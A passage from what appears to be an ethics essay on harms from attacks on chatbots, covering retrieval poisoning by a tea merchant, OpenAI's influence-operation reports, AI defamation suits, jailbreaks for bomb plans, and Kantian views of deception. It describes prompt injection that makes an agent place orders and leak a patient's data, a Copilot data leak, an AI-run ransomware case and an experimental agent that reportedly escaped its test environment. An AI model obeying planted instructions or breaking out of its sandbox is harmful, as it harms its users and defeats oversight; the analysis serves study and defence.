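How much harm an attack adds depends on which act we are judging. To judge the merchant's conduct, we compare it with selling tea honestly. To judge the jailbreak alone, we compare it with the same merchant writing the article by hand, so the added harm may be no more than a few extra articles. To judge the developer of a lax chatbot, we compare the result with what the merchant would have got from another company's model. We can easily confuse these comparisons and blame a chatbot for harm that the merchant would have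 done without it.

Consequentialists also have to allow for luck. An article that nobody reads does no harm, but the merchant couldn't have known that nobody would read it. Many consequentialists therefore judge a decision by the effects the person could have expected at the time. A harder problem arises when two merchants publish the same lie and either article alone would have misled the patient. Neither merchant made a difference alone, yet the patient is worse off because of them. One answer is to ask what difference the two made together, which will matter when several companies sell similar models.

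### An argument in five premises

The consequentialist case for alarm about attacks on chatbots has five premises:

1. Attacks produce more falsehoods.
2. People come across them.
3. People believe them.
4. The beliefs lead to damage.
5. The damage would not have happened anyway.

Each premise is a matter of degree, so it helps to write the argument as a product:

added harm = falsehoods × people who meet each one × share who believe it × damage per believer × share of the damage that would not have happened anyway

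The total is small if any of these factors is close to zero, so a sceptic only has to show that one of them is. But if enough people use chatbots, the total can be large even when most of the factors are modest.

### Supply, demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier make the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023). They grant that generative AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but deny that people will therefore consume more of them. Extra supply raises consumption only if falsehoods were scarce or people wanted more than they could find. Neither seems true. Falsehoods were already easy to produce, and many go unnoticed. People who want false stories can find them easily, partly because they care more about the broad narrative than the details.

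The evidence for this is fairly good. False stories are rarely behind paywalls, yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and a small, very active group accounts for most of it. This group stands out for its low trust in institutions or strong partisanship rather than for better access. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find across the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that reliable news far outweighs misleading content. To reverse this, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

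That last figure is a reason to worry less about society as a whole. It is less relevant to the patient, who can have a stroke even when the information available is excellent overall.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply this argument to elections. They expect AI to have little effect even if people used it only to produce misinformation, because a falsehood does nothing until somebody sees it, and attention is limited. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 American presidential election. A false article has to compete for attention with those advertisements and with entertainment.

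This is a strong objection to alarm about jailbreaks, because a jailbreak gives the merchant an article but no readers, and finding readers was always the expensive part. It is weaker against alarm about planted pages, because the patient is already using the chatbot that repeats them.

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the errors that chatbots make for well-intentioned users because they saw no clear way for these to become a significant risk to society. They were considering accidental errors, not planted ones. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence in a data void, but see no reason why it would do better there than authentic content. However, a data void contains hardly any authentic content to compete with it.

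This exception matters more if many people ask chatbots such questions. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms*, writes that millions of people now use chatbots to find or create information about elections. Both can be true, since 7% of a large country is millions of people. The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, as *Misinformation reloaded* acknowledges, so it is less informative about places where a chatbot has few good sources to draw on.

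The alarmed side also replies that AI helps with distribution as well as writing. Wei and colleagues list studies in which language models rewrite a claim to get past detectors, adapt it to local audiences, and run invented personas that comment on one another's posts. Forty fake commenters can make a claim look popular, which may bring in real readers. Propagandists used to have to pay people to run such personas. But much of this research consists of simulated campaigns and laboratory attacks on detection systems, so it shows what propagandists could do but not whether they get an audience.

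### OpenAI's reports on influence operations

Much of the evidence about how propagandists use chatbots comes from OpenAI. The company bans accounts that it links to influence operations (organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them) and publishes reports on what the accounts did. It rates the operations' reach on the Breakout Scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a 1 means an operation stayed within one community or platform, and a 6 means it triggered a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. The table lists operations from four reports published in 2026.

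| Operation (month of report) | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina (February) | Articles and comments | Few reactions on Facebook; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", likely Russian, aimed at Africa (February) | Long articles and posts | Little on social media; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
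| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar (February) | Posts, comments and translations | Wide on X and Telegram; no pickup by mainstream news | High 3 |
| Two likely Chinese groups criticising US technology policy (June) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a purported think tank promoted from Russia (August) | Promotional posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers | Low 3 |
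| "Dark Clark", Russian, aimed at Latin America (October) | Internal reports | Public reaction from a European politician | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iranian (October) | Articles, pitches to editors and comments | Almost 100 articles published | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes something close to an experiment on distribution. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably made the difference, as Simon and Altay would predict. This is only one batch, and the tweets were not identical, but the gap in views is very large.

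OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), supports the sceptics' argument about supply. Investigators checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Copying takes even less effort than asking a chatbot, and it let the operators disguise the site with real scholarship.

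AI may have added more to the operations that got furthest, which placed their material in real news outlets. "No Bell" published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen, who does not seem to exist. The Iranian operation used seven such authors. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, says AI gave the Iranians English that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He says they would have struggled more with this a few years ago.

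That is a problem for the sceptics' argument, which relies on editors to keep falsehoods away from most readers. Better writing can get an article past an editor who already has an audience, even if it doesn't increase anyone's attention span. The outlets were mostly small or medium-sized, though, and one of them, the community section of Daily Kos, publishes posts without review.

AI seems to have contributed little to the reach of the operation with the highest rating. According to NPR, the Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested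 banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it to forge leaked documents, but that local employees who did not know who they were working for did much of the front organisation's research. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The rating measures how far a story spread, and a politician's suggestion is still far from becoming law.

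### Misuse without a jailbreak

Few of these operators seem to have needed to defeat a safeguard. Neither the August report nor the June one, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes a jailbreak. The operators used VPNs to hide their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and then made fairly ordinary requests. One group asked for comic strips about rising electricity prices, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. The deception was in the accounts that posted the material, which posed as Americans.

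ChatGPT's safeguards did stop some requests, such as those for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. But the other Chinese group got large batches of comments that included antisemitic tropes, which a stricter model could have refused. The comic strips would have been harder to refuse without also refusing them to an American worried about an electricity bill. In cases like this, any harm the chatbot adds comes from the same abilities that make it useful to ordinary people.

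OpenAI is reporting on misuse of its own product, and only on the misuse it catches. It has an interest in looking vigilant and in finding that its product made little difference. The June report also concerns campaigns against OpenAI and the data centres that its industry depends on. Operators who paste their internal reports into ChatGPT are easy to catch, so more careful ones may be missing from the sample. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers are also missing, and one Chinese operator's notes suggest that colleagues did this with DeepSeek and Qwen. Someone who plants web pages for chatbots to find doesn't need a ChatGPT account, so we can learn almost nothing from the reports about how common retrieval poisoning is.

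The ratings have risen. None of the five operations in an earlier OpenAI report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the two October campaigns as the first the company considers high-impact. This may be because operators are getting better, or because OpenAI is getting better at tracing what they do. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree with the sceptics that AI caused no catastrophe in the 2024 elections, but warn against mistaking this for stability.

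### Trust in chatbots

On the third premise, Simon and Altay argue that people are hard to fool. A meta-analysis with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at recognising false news and err more often by doubting true news than by believing false news. Political persuasion also usually fails. Forty field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections found an average effect of zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

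Conversations with chatbots have changed opinions much more than that, but mostly among paid participants in studies. Simon and Altay also suggested in 2025 that chatbots persuade by supplying facts, and so might be less persuasive when arguing for something false. The later experiments on conspiracy theories have weakened that suggestion, because the chatbot increased belief in a theory about as much as it reduced it.

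The advertising studies may also be the wrong comparison for a patient, who has no party loyalty to defend. Simon and Altay themselves point out that people change their minds at once when they trust the source, as they did when journalists reported that Queen Elizabeth II had died. In the 2024 survey, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for news about politics, but Simon and Altay expect trust to rise as chatbots become more accurate and more people use them.

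Greater accuracy could therefore make a planted falsehood more dangerous. Users would soon learn to check a chatbot that got a third of all questions wrong, but they learn to trust one that is right about nearly everything and wrong mainly in data voids, and they have no way of knowing that birch-leaf tea is an exception. There would be fewer false answers, but people would believe a larger share of them.

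General warnings about AI may not help much. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI as a source lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's effect. Rebutting the article afterwards did reduce its effect. The patient would therefore need a rebuttal of the claim about the tea, which does not exist in a data void.

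### From belief to damage

Many false beliefs do no damage. Simon and Altay note that fact-checks reliably correct mistaken beliefs but barely affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. If correcting a belief changes so little, acquiring it may not have changed much either. People also share stories they don't really believe, because the stories would be interesting if true.

This argument is more convincing for votes than for medicine. Party loyalty keeps people voting the same way when their beliefs about a candidate change, but a patient may have no comparable reason to keep taking a medicine. Simon and Altay say that persuasion has little effect when it goes against what people already want, but some patients already want to stop taking their medicine.

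A false message can do damage even if few people believe it. The Russian hoax in Peru had to convince only a few people who could put an event on a school calendar. A forged message to a hospital's pharmacy could do more harm than a false article with a million indifferent readers, and view counts wouldn't measure that harm.

The alarmed side also fears that if people meet enough falsehoods, or just hear often enough that chatbots repeat propaganda, they may stop expecting to agree with their neighbours about basic facts. Politicians could then benefit from dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is known as the "liar's dividend". Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that such dismissals are older than generative AI and depend more on partisanship and trust in the politician than on the technology. Simon and Altay add that people in many countries still turn to mainstream news even when they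 don't trust it much.

A consequentialist can't ignore this slow damage merely because each attack contributes too little to notice. Ten thousand such attacks might add up to a serious loss or to very little, and the surveys the sceptics cite are evidence against any collapse so far. *Misinformation reloaded* points out that excessive warnings about AI can also reduce people's trust in accurate news, so someone who exaggerates the danger may add to the damage they want to prevent.

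### What would have happened anyway

A chatbot's refusal may prevent little harm, as a case in OpenAI's February report shows. In October 2025, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

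The campaign failed, so we can't conclude that the refusal achieved nothing. OpenAI found YouTube videos with four views at most, and the best-performing meme it could find on the art site Pixiv had 108. The operator admitted in a report that platforms had taken down almost 200 accounts within days. A plan from ChatGPT might have worked better or failed in the same way, and one example isn't enough to tell which. The case does show that the fifth objection holds only if the substitute works as well as ChatGPT.

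Companies can abuse the argument from substitution. Each can say that if its model refuses, a rival's will comply, so its own compliance adds no harm. If all of them reason like this, the propagandist can choose between several willing chatbots. Like the two merchants, the companies could have made a difference by refusing together. But they can't stop people from using models they have already downloaded, so refusals reduce harm only to the extent that the companies' models are better than those or easier to use.

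For readers, the added harm depends on whether they would have found the same message elsewhere. A committed opponent of vaccines who reads an article from a jailbroken chatbot would probably have found another like it, so the article adds little harm. The patient who asked an honest question would not have looked for a substitute. Without the merchant's page, the chatbot might have said that it knew of no evidence for the tea, and the patient would have kept taking the tablets. Most of the added harm therefore probably falls on people who weren't looking for a falsehood, and the sceptics have the least evidence about them.

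### A calculation for a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them asks about a subject on which almost all the available pages were planted. That is 1,000 people. The 1-in-1,000 share is hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

If we assume for now that everyone believes the chatbot, it misleads 50 people when 5% of its answers are false, as in the study of 416 answers about Pravda stories. In the later test on neglected subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 presented such claims as true about 20% of the time, and Mistral Large about 34%. The chatbot would mislead about 196 people at the first rate and 341 at the second. These rates fit this example better because it also concerns a neglected subject.

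These people might have fared no better with a search engine, which could have shown them the same planted pages. The harm added by the chatbot therefore excludes people whom a search engine would also have misled. The table subtracts them using three possible rates at which a search engine misleads people, which are also invented.

| Share misled by a search engine | Chatbot at 5% | Chatbot at about 20% | Chatbot at about 34% |
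|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (20 people) | 30 more | 176 more | 321 more |
| 10% (100 people) | 50 fewer | 96 more | 241 more |
| 30% (300 people) | 250 fewer | 104 fewer | 41 more |

The result can be positive or negative, so a false-answer rate alone doesn't show whether a chatbot does harm. The true rate for search engines could be high or low. A list of results shows the seller's web address, which might make the patient suspicious, but it also shows the patient the planted page without the caveats a good chatbot would add.

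Some people may be worse off even when total harm falls. A chatbot that misleads 50 fewer people than a search engine might have protected 80 people and misled 30 others whom the search engine would have served well. A consequentialist who simply adds up harms will prefer the chatbot, but those 30 people may disagree.

The search engine is the right comparison for judging the chatbot but not the merchant, whose planted pages would have misled people through the search engine too. To measure the harm the merchant caused, one should subtract only the errors that would have occurred without those pages. If the chatbot would have invented the same claim for 10 of the 1,000 askers, the merchant's pages account for 40, 186 or 331 of the false answers.

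A false answer does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Suppose half the people who get one believe it, one in ten believers stops taking tablets, and one in fifty of those has a stroke within a year as a result. Among a million users, the three rates then lead to 0.05, 0.2 and 0.34 strokes, before any subtraction. Among a billion, they lead to 50, 196 and 341. A harm that is barely noticeable among a million users can therefore be large across a whole population, even though each user's risk is the same.

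All the numbers after the false-answer rates are guesses, and errors in them multiply. If all five factors (the share who ask, the false-answer rate, and the shares who believe, stop and have a stroke) were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 243. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure, starting with the search engine's error rate, than for predicting strokes.

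### Expected value and precaution

Consequentialists usually decide under uncertainty by multiplying each possible harm by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the option with the lowest total. This method already gives weight to rare disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a false claim about a treatment leads to 100,000 deaths during an epidemic equals ten expected deaths, so it counts as worse than one certain death.

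It also means that a typical failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the operations that OpenAI describes reached few people, but one drew in a European politician. The six tweets averaged at least 25,000 views each because one was so popular; another had only 57. When a few cases account for most of the effect, someone who looks at a typical case will underestimate the average. A sample of thirty operations may also include none of the kind that matters most.

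Expected value gives less guidance when nobody knows the probability. If the chance of the epidemic disaster could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere between 10 and 0.01. Supporters of precaution say that when the possible harm is grave or irreversible, people should act without waiting for a better estimate.

Measures against misinformation carry risks too, so precaution can't mean avoiding every possible disaster. A chatbot that refused to discuss obscure remedies might send the patient to the merchant's website. Repeated warnings might make people distrust accurate medical advice, and people already doubt true news too readily. Because we can imagine either action or inaction leading to disaster, a rule that forbids any risk of disaster would forbid both.

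A more workable rule would let a rare, grave outcome dominate the decision when evidence shows it could happen, a correction would arrive too late, and the precaution would be a small burden if the fear turned out to be wrong. False medical advice in a data void meets the first two conditions, since chatbots do repeat planted claims and a stroke can't be undone. A false story about a candidate after voting has begun may meet them too. A small shift in opinion about a tax does not, because it can fade and there is time to argue back.

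Whether the third condition holds depends on the precaution. If a chatbot tells the patient that its only source for a claim is a company selling the product, little is lost even if Simon and Altay are right. Refusing all questions about herbal remedies would be much harder to justify. For political propaganda in rich countries with plenty of good reporting, the sceptics' evidence is probably strong enough to justify relying on an ordinary estimate of expected harm. The case for precaution is stronger for health questions in languages and countries with few reliable sources, where a false answer could be most dangerous and hardly anybody has measured how often chatbots give one.

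## Harms other than misinformation

In the calculation about birch-leaf tea, patients come to harm only after they believe something false. Attacks on chatbots can also harm people who have not been misled and never see the output, such as bystanders at a bombing.

These harms differ in what makes the output harmful. Some output does damage because it is false, such as an accusation of fraud against an honest shopkeeper, but instructions for a bomb are dangerous because they are accurate. With a scammer's love letter or a sexual image made from a holiday photo, the harm depends on the person targeted. An assistant that can send email and spend money may also do harm through its actions, even if the text it writes is harmless. These types of harm overlap, since most scams contain lies, but they call for different remedies.

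### False statements about people

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. It is a form of misinformation, but it mainly harms the person described rather than the reader who believes it.

Most of the documented cases began with ordinary use. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the system had confused them with other companies, and none of the pages it cited made that link. UTS (2026) reports that a user only had to accept Google's suggestion to add "scam" to a publisher's name to see the claims. In May 2026, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from spreading them. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists three related German rulings from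 the previous nine months.

The damage can be large. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts and the company is seeking more than $100 million. An attacker could cause the same harm on purpose. The tea merchant, for example, might plant pages accusing a rival of selling contaminated tea.

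The parties to one defamation lawsuit disagree about whether there was an attack. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's reply that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled. If Starbuck was the only reader, the statements can't have damaged his reputation, however he obtained them.

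In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Starbuck says that two people asked him about accusations they had got from Google's AI, and that the AI said it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge let the case continue without deciding whether any of this was true, because at this stage Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible. The figure deserves little weight until Google's records confirm it, because a chatbot can't normally see other people's conversations and may have made up the number as well as the accusations.

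### True information that helps an attacker

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition deliberately excludes harm from falsehoods. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a competent person could work out in detail.

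Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", which can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods and targets to choose from, so pointing out the most promising ones saves them a long search. This weakens the defence that a chatbot only repeats what is on the web. In the US auditors' tests of four chatbots, two produced plans for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Mascaro (2026) writes in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan recommended a particular date because public events would draw crowds. Events calendars are public, but the chatbot chose the date and fitted it into a plan.

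The auditors had to get past safeguards, but ordinary requests sometimes work. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violence and tested the default free versions of ten chatbots in November and December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). ASIS International reports that eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. But "help" ranged from a map of a high school campus to a remark about which shrapnel is more lethal, and Gizmodo found the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. The study shows that would-be attackers can often get something useful, though less than a workable plan, just by asking.

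Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of the internet, found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). The group might have found the same information elsewhere, so this doesn't show that the chatbot added to the harm. On hacking, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that attackers use language models to work faster but rarely to do anything new (*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*).

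### Why more speech doesn't help

People usually counter a falsehood with more speech, which can give others a reason to stop believing it. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell below its starting level after a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. Rebuttal doesn't work against accurate instructions for making a poison, because the reader has no false belief to correct and can't be made to forget the instructions.

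Errors can make harmful instructions less dangerous. If a chatbot invents a step in instructions for making a poison, the poison may not work, and correcting the mistake would make the answer more dangerous. Hallucination is a serious fault in a medical answer, but here it can accidentally prevent harm, though a badly made bomb can still kill people nearby.

Bostrom notes, however, that some dangers come from partial information, so the best response may be to provide more. A software flaw, for example, is most dangerous while attackers know about it and users don't, and telling users how to repair it protects them. Suppression can also backfire by signalling that a secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's rather dull *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to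 ignore it, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the danger.

### Output aimed at a person

In a scam, the chatbot's text may be unremarkable. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that used a fake dating agency to defraud men in Indonesia. Advertisements led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Staff then took over on Telegram, sending affectionate messages and demanding larger and larger payments for invented "missions" and fees. In one letter, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200) to correct a nonexistent data error.

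OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but this estimate is based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and the company couldn't verify it. The report mentions no jailbreak. The scammers asked for advertisements, bookkeeping and translations between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A second group posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, and mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages. It also had ChatGPT make fake bar association cards, which a stricter model might have refused to do.

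Sexual images can do harm even when they deceive nobody. Quinn Emanuel reports that in January 2026 a woman filed a class action against xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had made sexualised images from photos she had posted. An "AI-generated" label would correct any false belief that the scene took place, but she would still have to live with strangers and colleagues seeing the images. The main wrong is using her body without her consent.

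People who want fake nude images often don't need to attack a chatbot, because some apps exist to make them. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, one study found that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in simulating the undressing of women. A jailbreak is needed only when someone wants to use a general chatbot whose developer forbids these images.

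### Assistants that act

Developers call a model an agent when it can take actions such as sending email, running programs or paying for things. Suppose the patient asks an agent to summarise a page about hypertension, and the page contains a hidden instruction to order a year's supply of birch-leaf tea and email the merchant a list of the patient's medicines. The patient reads an accurate summary and later discovers the order on a bank statement. Unlike most of the scams, this harm depends on an attack, because the user asked for nothing harmful.

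In June 2025, the company Aim Security showed that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak confidential data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

An agent can also carry out a crime for its own user. Happe and colleagues write that in July 2026 a language model ran an entire ransomware operation, the first documented case of its kind. In such operations, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Someone also used freely available software to have an AI agent hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. An attacker who runs a downloaded model may not need a jailbreak, and recent research suggests that small models can compete with the leading ones at such work.

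An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. An experimental OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked an AI platform, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. State attorneys general accuse the company of running the July 2026 test without its normal safeguards. The owner of a hacked system suffers much the same damage whether a criminal directed the agent, the agent followed a hidden instruction, or a test went wrong.

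### Comparing the harms

The table gives rough judgements, and individual cases vary a great deal.

| Harm | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Number of victims | Tracing the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A lost livelihood, or threats | Partly, if a correction reaches the same readers | Usually one person or firm | Hard if someone planted pages under false names; often there is no attacker |
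| Help with weapons | Death, possibly on a mass scale | No | Usually none, but possibly thousands | Possible through chat records, unless the model was a downloaded one |
| Scams | Lost savings | Sometimes, if a bank recovers the money | Possibly hundreds a month for one network | Accounts are fairly easy to find, the people behind them less so |
| Sexual images | Lasting humiliation, or blackmail | Hardly, once copies circulate | One per image, but many per app | Depends on the app's records |
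| A misled assistant | Stolen money or data | Money sometimes, leaked data no | Anyone whose assistant reads the planted text | Hard, because the victim's own account took the action |

Corrections are less effective against defamation than against false beliefs about vaccines. A newspaper can print a correction for the readers who saw the original, but a chatbot answers in private, so the person it defamed doesn't know who saw the claim. Starbuck could reassure the two people who asked, but not those who didn't. Even after Google stopped showing the statements about the Munich publishers, the court found that nothing prevented Google's algorithms from generating them again.

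More severe harms are also not necessarily more frequent. Most people who ask a chatbot about explosives will never hurt anyone, so very few of these conversations are dangerous. Someone running a romance scam, by contrast, intends to take money from every person who replies.

Tracing misuse depends partly on how careless the attackers are. Some of the Cambodian scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Developers have no such conversations to inspect when someone runs a downloaded model, and IISD's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report says misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. With agents, even a complete record may not explain why the agent chose a particular target, according to Happe and colleagues.

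### One score for different harms

Safety tests often obscure these differences by reporting a single harmfulness score or rate of unsafe answers. Suppose a test contains 50 requests for defamatory posts and 50 for help with weapons, and scores each answer from 0 to 4. Model A writes 20 defamatory posts, each scoring 2, and refuses everything else. Model B refuses all the defamation requests but gives five accurate answers about weapons, each scoring 4. Model A averages 0.4 and Model B 0.2, so B looks twice as safe, even though only B's answers might help someone commit mass murder.

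The tester could give weapons answers more weight. B would rank as worse than A only if one weapons answer counted for more than four defamatory posts. Choosing that ratio is a moral judgement about how many damaged reputations are as bad as a small chance of mass death, and a reader who sees only the average won't know what the tester decided.

A single scoring rule also can't handle accuracy, which should raise the harm score of an answer about explosives but lower that of an accusation against a named person. The test of violent teenagers had a simpler version of this fault, because its headline figure counted a campus map and advice about shrapnel equally. Four or five separate figures would still be short enough for people choosing a chatbot to compare. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, already gives a separate estimate of the cost of a jailbreak for cyberattacks.

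### Refusals that misfire

A developer can have a chatbot refuse some weapons questions based on their subject alone, regardless of who is asking. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent inconveniences a few chemists, while checking the instructions for accuracy would only help a poisoner. If the chatbot treated defamation the same way, it would refuse to say anything damaging about a named person, even that a court had convicted a financial adviser of fraud. It would do better to check the accusation and name its source.

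Neither approach would stop the dating scam, because a request to translate an affectionate message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone in love. OpenAI instead banned clusters of accounts after looking at their behaviour over many conversations. This can work against scammers, who keep needing new messages, but it comes too late when a single answer gives a poisoner the missing step.

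When an outsider has misled an assistant, refusing the user's request punishes the victim. The patient's request for a summary was reasonable, and the assistant should have completed it and ignored the hidden line. Since models can't reliably tell a user's requests from instructions planted by outsiders, a useful backup is to require the user's approval before any payment or email, with the amount and recipient clearly shown. The patient would then see the order for a year's supply of tea and cancel it. Happe and colleagues point out that such approval protects well-meaning users from accidents but does nothing against criminals, who will approve the attack.

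## Deception, manipulation and injustice as wrongs in themselves

Suppose a patient believes a chatbot's false claim about birch-leaf tea, tries a cup, hates the taste and goes on taking the tablets. The merchant who planted the page behind the claim has misled the patient without harming them. A consequentialist can still blame the merchant for risking the patient's health. But the patient may object instead that the merchant had no business tampering with their beliefs. Philosophers explain complaints like this in several ways, and they don't always agree about which attacks are wrong.

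### Why a deceived person can't consent

The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that lying was always wrong. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, traces this view to his principle that we must treat humanity always as an end and never only as a means. By "humanity" Kant means people's capacity to choose their own ends by reasoning. The argument against deception runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to treat someone's capacity for choice merely as a means.
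2. You do this if you act towards them in a way they cannot possibly assent to.
3. People can assent to what you are doing only if they know what is going on and have some power over it.
4. Deception works only on people who don't know what is going on.
5. So the people you deceive cannot assent, and deceiving them is wrong even if it does no damage.

The claim is that victims cannot agree to being deceived, not that they would object if they knew. Korsgaard imagines someone who asks her for a loan and falsely promises to repay it. She sees through the promise but hands over the money anyway, because she wants the person to have it. She has then made a gift, perhaps while pretending to accept the promise, but she hasn't accepted a false promise. Similarly, a patient who knows that the merchant wrote the page and buys the tea anyway is responding to an advertisement. The merchant planned for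 the patient to mistake the page for independent advice, and nobody can go along with that plan while knowing about it.

This is why it makes sense to judge a company's pages for chatbots by whether they would still work if users knew about them.

Korsgaard compares the deceiver to someone operating a machine, who looks for the levers that will make another person's reason produce the result he wants. A merchant who hides an instruction in a web page first manipulates an actual machine, the chatbot. That step may wrong nobody, but the merchant then uses the chatbot to manipulate the patient.

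The argument has two weaknesses. It doesn't measure how serious a deception is, since a lie about a shop's opening hours fails the test just as a lie about blood pressure does. It may also condemn too much. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against Korsgaard and the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that a lie to an innocent and competent person can sometimes respect their autonomy. One possible example is a medical student who asks a chatbot to slip one false claim into every answer, as practice in spotting errors. The chatbot may then deceive the student at the student's own request.

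Korsgaard could reply that the student knows in general terms what is going on. But then we need to know how general that knowledge can be. If a company's terms of use said that answers may contain material planted by outsiders, it would be absurd to conclude that everyone who clicked "accept" had agreed to the merchant's scheme. The student differs from the patient in having chosen to be deceived for a purpose of their own.

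### Deceiving a deceiver

Kant also proposed testing whether a method would still achieve its purpose if everyone used it. False promises fail this test because people would stop believing promises. Planted pages fail too, because if every seller set up fake independent medical websites, patients would stop trusting what chatbots find on such sites.

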